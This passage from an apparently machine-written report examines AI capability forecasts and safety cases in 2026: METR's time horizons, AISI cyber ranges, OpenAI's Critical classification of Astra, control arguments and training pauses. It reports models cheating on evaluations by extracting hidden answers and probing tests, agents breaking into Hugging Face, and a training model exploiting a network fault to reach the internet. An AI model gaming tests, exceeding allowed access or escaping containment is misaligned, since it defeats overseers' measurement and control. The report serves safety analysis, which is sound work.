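- It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results.

METR assumed that these statements were true and did not independently verify them. OpenAI also gave it confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling. METR had already chosen the 60-day shift by then, and said afterwards that it was more confident in the ceiling. Because the information is confidential, nobody outside the two organisations can check the reasons for that increased confidence.

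A non-disclosure agreement also limited METR, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and said it had changed no conclusions as a result. The evaluation took about two weeks. On 11 November OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results, so METR would ideally rerun its tests.

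Even if every assurance was accepted, the forecast depended on the trend continuing. METR wrote that it "cannot rule out significant trend-breaks", for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation. It had also been making projections for only about eight months, so it had little track record. METR hoped that developers' own plans would inform its later assessments.

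### OpenAI's models up to April 2026

METR's chart of time horizons gives these results for models released after the forecast:

| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6h34m |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6h30m |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5h42m |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11h59m |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

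OpenAI's longest measured horizon, GPT-5.2's 6h34m, was about half of the 13h25m bound. METR later put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 3h57m on the revised task set that it also used for these newer models. From there, doubling every 120 days would have brought the horizon to about 5 hours by the end of December and 10 hours by the end of April. Doubling every 207 days would have brought it to about 4.5 and 6.8 hours. GPT-5.2 was therefore ahead of both trends when it came out. But neither of the two later OpenAI models beat it, so by the end of April OpenAI's best result was well below the faster trend and slightly below the slower one.

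The forecast appears to have held, but the test was lenient because the bound allowed for models that OpenAI had built and not yet released, whereas METR's chart covers only public models. METR also lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, so the chart may be missing OpenAI's most capable model of that spring. If its internal models were 60 days ahead, as METR had assumed, a fair comparison should include any model OpenAI released by the end of June. One such model is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR (2026) estimated at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

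Cheating had probably begun to obscure the results earlier. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith put GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours under standard scoring and reported that the model had tried to game the test. By one unconfirmed account, counting the runs with such attempts as successes raises the figure to about 13 hours, almost exactly the bound. In the November evaluation, the same scoring change had added only about an hour.

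### Two revisions of the measure

METR also changed the measure during the forecast period, so the figures from before and after are not on the same scale. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though people had timed only five of those. METR also switched to different testing software, which made a relatively small difference.

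GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Raising the newest models and lowering the oldest makes the trend steeper:

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows little of the change because METR did not retest the earliest models and kept their old estimates. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. At the two rates in the last row, the horizon would become 3.2 or 4.1 times as long over six months, so some of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR included.

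In March, METR (2026) reported a second change. Its fitting method had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which flattened the curve for every model. The strongest models succeed at most of the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex appear to predate it, so they may be somewhat high.

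The new tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from 2h42m to 3h57m. Raising the November bound in the same proportion would put it at about 19.6 hours, and the March correction would lower that by up to a fifth. On the current scale, the bound is therefore between about 15 and 20 hours, which leaves OpenAI's models, as METR scored them, even further below it.

Other reasonable choices also change the results. In METR's analysis, task selection often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is equivalent to several months of progress. Fitting a different curve could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11h59m to 7h11m if METR uses only private tasks, because the model did unusually well on five public ones about AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects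 that a few tasks have a large influence on the estimate.

A model's 50% time horizon can fall when its performance improves, because the horizon is calculated from a fitted curve. When METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 result as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Anyone using the 50% horizon as a warning sign would therefore have been less concerned by the better performance.

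### Another developer, and the end of the scale

Anthropic's models were closer to the bound than OpenAI's. Opus 4.6 reached 11h59m in February. If the correction lowered METR's first estimate by the full 20%, that estimate was about 15 hours, which is above 13h25m. METR estimated at least 16 hours for the early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecast was about OpenAI and rested on the growth rate of OpenAI's own models, so these results do not refute it. But they show that a regulator could be misled by reading one company's forecast as a forecast for the industry. A forecast for every developer would have to start from the best model at any company and allow for the fastest-improving company.

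METR also could not tell whether Mythos Preview was above or below the 20 hours it had called safe, because the interval covers both. When it added the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In its winter progress report, it had already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

METR could have anticipated this from its November data. To estimate the longest horizon the old suite could measure, it had considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. That agent would have scored about 10 hours, or 15h35m without the faulty tasks, and METR considered both figures biased upwards. The projected 13h25m was therefore already close to the suite's limit when METR published it, and the 20-hour upper bound was beyond that limit.

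Apart from that, the November forecast is a better model for a safety case than most of the developers' buffers, because it gave a number and a date. Its 20-hour ceiling was 7.4 times the measured horizon of 2h42m, a margin of 2.9 doublings. After subtracting the 60 days, that margin lasts about nine and a half months at a four-month doubling time and six and a half months at 89 days, so a six-month limit was defensible on either trend if the measurement was right. If the true horizon was 5h50m, the margin was only 1.8 doublings and would have run out in about five months on the four-month trend and just over three months on the 89-day trend.

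This suggests spending more effort on the measurement than on estimating the growth rate. Anyone who repeats the exercise should decide in advance how to score cheating, keep running the old tasks alongside the new ones until the forecast period ends, and build tasks longer than the projected horizon before publishing the projection. The longer tasks are expensive to build because someone has to spend days on each one to time it.

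## What happens when a trend breaks

METR's six-month forecast for OpenAI's models assumed that the trend would hold, and every argument of this kind makes the same assumption. It can fail in four ways:

- The slope changes. Capability keeps growing steadily, but at a faster rate.
- The level jumps. One model lands far above the curve, and growth then continues at the old rate.
- The drivers change. Developers start improving their models by a new method, which may or may not show in the scores.
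- The measure fails. The scores stop tracking what the models can do.

In the running example, the score is 8 hours in March, doubles every three months, and reaches the danger level of 40 hours in just under seven months. If a new training method doubles the score overnight in April, the company loses three months, and the product becomes dangerous about four months after the March test. If the doubling time instead falls from three months to two right after the test, the product becomes dangerous only about three weeks later than it would with the overnight jump.

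After a jump, the company can restart its forecast from the higher score and keep the old growth rate. After a change of slope, it also has to shorten every later forecast. But the company can't tell which has happened from one surprising score, and the next score may not arrive for three months.

### The UK's cyber series

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) record of models' hacking ability shows how hard it is to tell a jump from a change of slope. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises behind its time horizons and used experts' estimates for the rest. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

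In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A safety case written in November and valid for one year would have allowed for about 2.8-fold growth. At the February rate, the horizon would grow nearly 6-fold in a year.

The February figure covers growth since late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Most of that period had passed by November, so the faster growth had probably begun before AISI published the slower estimate. Forecasters often recognise a new trend late because they need results from several models to estimate it.

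Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. This caution was reasonable because only six of its exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI could therefore tell that both models were well above the earlier trends, but not how far above.

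The earlier trend was more robust. Its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, and adding Mythos Preview lowered it only to 4 months.

A developer writing a safety case in May 2026 could not wait to learn whether the break was a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. The sensible course was to allow for both by starting from the new models' scores and assuming the faster growth rate. This is more cautious than necessary if the break was only a jump, but the developer can lower the assumed rate if later models' scores show that it was too high.

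Later results favoured the pessimistic reading. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder simulated network than those Mythos Preview had faced. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route in. The two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier, failed every time.

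According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are under the $1,000 budget of the amateur attacker in the 2024 cyber template, though that attacker would also have to get past the safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the frontier advances by a factor of about 2.1 in five months. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

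A jump from no successes to all successes could still come from steady growth, because a pass-or-fail score hides partial progress. Help Net Security also lists several caveats from AISI's report: nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

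### New drivers behind an old curve

AISI's series sped up around the time developers changed how they improve their models. Until 2024, most gains came from pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, a much larger share has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's index of general ability also steepened in 2024.

The new driver, reinforcement learning, also favours different skills. It has improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

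Hacking, like coding, is quick to check, since an attack either gets into the system or does not. Work with live pathogens takes much longer to check. A developer that applies one growth rate to every dangerous capability will therefore probably underestimate hacking, and may overestimate skills that depend on slow experiments. It also cannot safely use hacking scores from the years when gains came from pre-training to forecast a model whose recent gains came from reinforcement learning, even if the old and new scores lie on the same line.

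AI itself may be the next driver of progress. If models do much of the research that produces their successors, progress could speed up without more staff or chips. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which involves a twofold acceleration, is a test for this.

Anthropic's conditions make the test stricter than it sounds. Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough, because it does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Gains from more employees or more computation do not count. The company must also think that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

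Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excluded progress at a constant rate because, even if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there could be a strong argument for expecting that rate to continue.

That is reasonable for a rule meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it is a reason for caution in a forecast. The trend would look smooth while one cause replaced another, only as long as the two effects cancelled out. If the slowdown in the other sources ended, the curve would steepen, and the past scores would have given no indication of it.

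Even a real doubling of the rate takes time to detect. Suppose the company in the example starts improving twice as fast in March, so its score doubles every six weeks. In June the score is 32 hours instead of the expected 16. If past models have sometimes scored twice what the curve predicted, the company cannot yet rule out ordinary scatter. About two weeks later the product reaches 40 hours. If the company waited for a second surprising quarter, it would discover the acceleration well after the model had become dangerous. This is a good reason for Anthropic's test to count expected progress as well as observed progress.

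Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was just as hard to settle from data. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. After that estimate, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her colleagues had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

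Access to unreleased models greatly changed how the break could be interpreted. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at the public models can argue that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then continued at its earlier rate. That explanation no longer fitted once METR added Anthropic's internal models. Outsiders may thus mistake a change of slope for a jump, and plan for too little growth afterwards. They also can't check METR's claim to have found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

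### When the measure fails

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not decide what its time horizon was. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

METR's three readings depend on what it did with these attempts:

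| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between the lowest and highest readings is at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underrate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability the task was not meant to test, although finding holes in the testing software is a hacking skill. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to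 more than five years of full-time work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of "the long-term trend in AI capabilities". Unlike the scores, the trend is at most weak evidence about this model, because the question was whether the model was still on it. METR's conclusion may well have been correct, but it is impossible to detect a break in a trend by using the trend to fill in a missing measurement.

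The usual remedy is to build harder tests. On 20 November, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In a METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about twice the 20-hour ceiling METR had used a year earlier.

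A measure can also fail by overstating what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate models' abilities in real research. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's models complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less.

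If Naam is right, benchmark-based forecasts overestimate dangers that resemble messy research work, so a developer relying on them loses time and money but not safety. This does not apply to hacking, because real targets give the attacker the same clear signal of success as a practice exercise does.

### Contradicting the conclusion or removing the reason

A break in the trend can damage a safety case by contradicting its conclusion. Suppose the company tests its product in June and it finishes 45-hour exercises. The product is then above the threshold, although the safety case concluded that it was below.

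Now suppose that the June score is 17 hours, close to the forecast, but the company learns that some of the exercises had leaked into the training data. Nothing shows that the product is dangerous, and it probably isn't. But the company no longer has a reason to believe that the product will stay below 40 hours until August, because it can't trust the score it would project from. The philosopher John Pollock called the first sort of objection a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater.

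A company clearly has a duty to act on a 45-hour result. An undercutting discovery is easier to ignore, because every score is still below the threshold and managers can truthfully say that no test has shown a problem. But an inability argument requires the developer to show that the model is too weak, so a lack of evidence that it is strong is not enough. AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 was an undercutting discovery for anyone who had relied on the old figure, even if their own model had not changed.

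How much of the safety case still holds depends on what was wrong. If only the growth rate was wrong, the latest test is still good evidence about the model as tested, so the company can keep selling that version while it works out an earlier expiry date. If the test itself was faulty, the company also has no reliable starting point for its extrapolation, and an earlier expiry date won't fix that.

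### Models that a company can restrict and models it cannot

*Safety cases for frontier AI* distinguishes between offering a model through a developer-run interface and publishing its weights, a difference that matters most after a trend breaks. With a hosted product, the company can remove the model's browser access, limit each customer's token use, restrict hacking requests to approved users or withdraw the product. These steps cost money and annoy customers, but they return the system to conditions under which the tests were valid.

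A company that has published the weights has none of these options. Its forecast must also cover a much longer period, because people can go on using the March weights for years. Suppose better scaffolds and cheaper computation double what those weights can do once a year, which is far slower than the frontier advances. The weights would still reach 40 hours in about two years and four months, and by then the company might have replaced its hosted product several times.

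Safeguards also differ. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled and said the results did not reflect performance in public use. That qualification is important for a hosted model but would matter much less for an open-weight one, since anyone with the weights can train away the refusals.

Hosting a model gives only partial protection when a trend breaks. The company has to notice the break before it can respond, and it cannot recover stolen weights, undo an attack that a customer has already carried out or delete a working exploit that a customer has saved. Even so, a developer of an open-weight model needs a larger safety margin from the start, and one that expects the trend to be unreliable has a strong reason not to publish the weights.

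### Triggers and dynamic safety cases

An expiry date on a safety case protects against expected growth, but not against a break in the trend the week after the developer signs the case. To guard against such a break, the developer has to specify in advance which observations would end the case early, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case requested.

A safety case applies only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so it needs revision when the context changes. A dynamic safety case builds this in. The developer ties each claim to something that it goes on measuring after release, and a bad reading reopens the claim. For the company in the example, it might look like this:

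| Claim | What the company monitors | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability doubles no faster than every 2.2 months | The score of each new checkpoint | A score more than twice the forecast |
| The causes of past growth persist | Its own training plans | A new training method or an unusually large run |
| New tools add no more than past ones did | The best results that outsiders get with the product | A public scaffold that beats the company's own |
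| The exercises still measure hacking ability | Cheating, and scores on the longest exercises | Frequent cheating, or success on nearly all the longest exercises |

Each row corresponds roughly to one thing that could go wrong, and the last row would have flagged both AISI's exercises and METR's tasks in the spring of 2026. The middle column is the weak point, because outsiders may hide their best scaffolds and a reading is only useful if it arrives early enough to act on.

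Problems that appear while a model is in use can also trigger a response when no test has. In July 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. It used those failures to design new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The failures concerned the model's behavior more than its capabilities, but the same steps would suit a capability break equally well. The response worked because access was limited and the company could withdraw it.

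### Assuming the threshold is crossed

When neither the trend nor the tests can show that a model is below a threshold, a developer can treat the model as if it were above it. This approach, called precautionary classification, is useful after a trend breaks because it does not require a forecast.

Whether to treat a model as dangerous after a trend breaks depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, C the loss from safeguards it turns out not to need, and H the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected loss when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H). If H is 99 times C, any probability above 1% is enough.

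A developer who classifies every model this way learns nothing from the threshold, and its staff may begin to treat the safeguards as a formality. The developer also needs to have the safeguards ready, and OpenAI's experience with hacking ability in 2026 shows what happens when they are only partly ready.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up unprecedented new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development. A company that finds out late that its model is Critical has therefore already been training it without those safeguards.

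In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification its system card described as precautionary. GPT-5.6 Sol was also at High that summer. After a few days of testing on an unreleased model called Astra in the first week of August, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical, as it reported the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

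OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

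The evidence for this came mostly from new tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and found two previously unknown flaws. In an exercise led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

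OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. The precautionary step worked as intended, because it brought in controls more than three weeks before the company was sure it needed them. The High level worked less well as a safety buffer. By the time of the August warning, Astra already existed, and OpenAI was still building the security for training it. Its framework called for those safeguards during development, but the company had no published forecast from which it could tell when to start building them.

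### Falling back on safeguards

Once OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to do serious harm. It released Astra anyway, arguing that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company moved from an inability argument to a control argument.

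A control argument needs different evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, to 8.5%. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice, and its other safeguards include classifiers that look for signs of abuse and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

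OpenAI tested whether Astra would break its own rules. In a simulated environment with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never tried. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July.

Developers that rely on safeguards still have to forecast, because attackers improve and can use other AI models to look for weaknesses. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's buffers at least gave warning while the models were still weak. A developer whose model has passed the threshold no longer has that buffer, so a wrong forecast about the safeguards has immediate consequences.

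### Safety cases for training

The events of the summer also mean that safety cases need to cover training. Most concern a finished model that people are about to use, but if training can produce a jump, the model may become dangerous before anyone runs the release tests.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's three-part September proposal for reinforcement learning runs, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, strengthen the isolated environments in which models run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. OpenAI said rigorous safety cases were harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

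None of the three parts depends on the model staying weak, which makes them more robust to a break than an inability argument. Containment still requires a smaller forecast, though. OpenAI suggested testing it by having checkpoints from frontier runs try to escape. A checkpoint can show only that the containment holds against a model of its own ability, and the model in training will be stronger by the end of the run. The developer still has to decide how much stronger the model may become before the containment is tested again.

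*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training used a fault in the way the system looked up internet addresses to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

By 18 November, OpenAI had started to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards again at each stage. This closes part of the gap between the evaluated checkpoint and the deployed system, since the last review comes after most of the changes. However, the process is internal, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and it cannot cover tools that customers add later.

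### Pausing

A pause is the strongest response, and developers used it several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and to extend its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

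If effective compute grows 15x a year, a two-week pause skips only about 11% growth, which would not correct a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two. A pause helps through what the developer builds during it, and a company that changed nothing would resume with the same risks.

While a large training run is paused, researchers can keep finding better methods, and the run may include several of them at once when it restarts. The developer should therefore expect the first model after a pause to be above the previous capability trend, and should test it sooner than the usual schedule requires.

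Holding back a single model has a similar limit. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Two weeks later, AISI published the result in which GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy at less than half GPT-6 Astra's cost.
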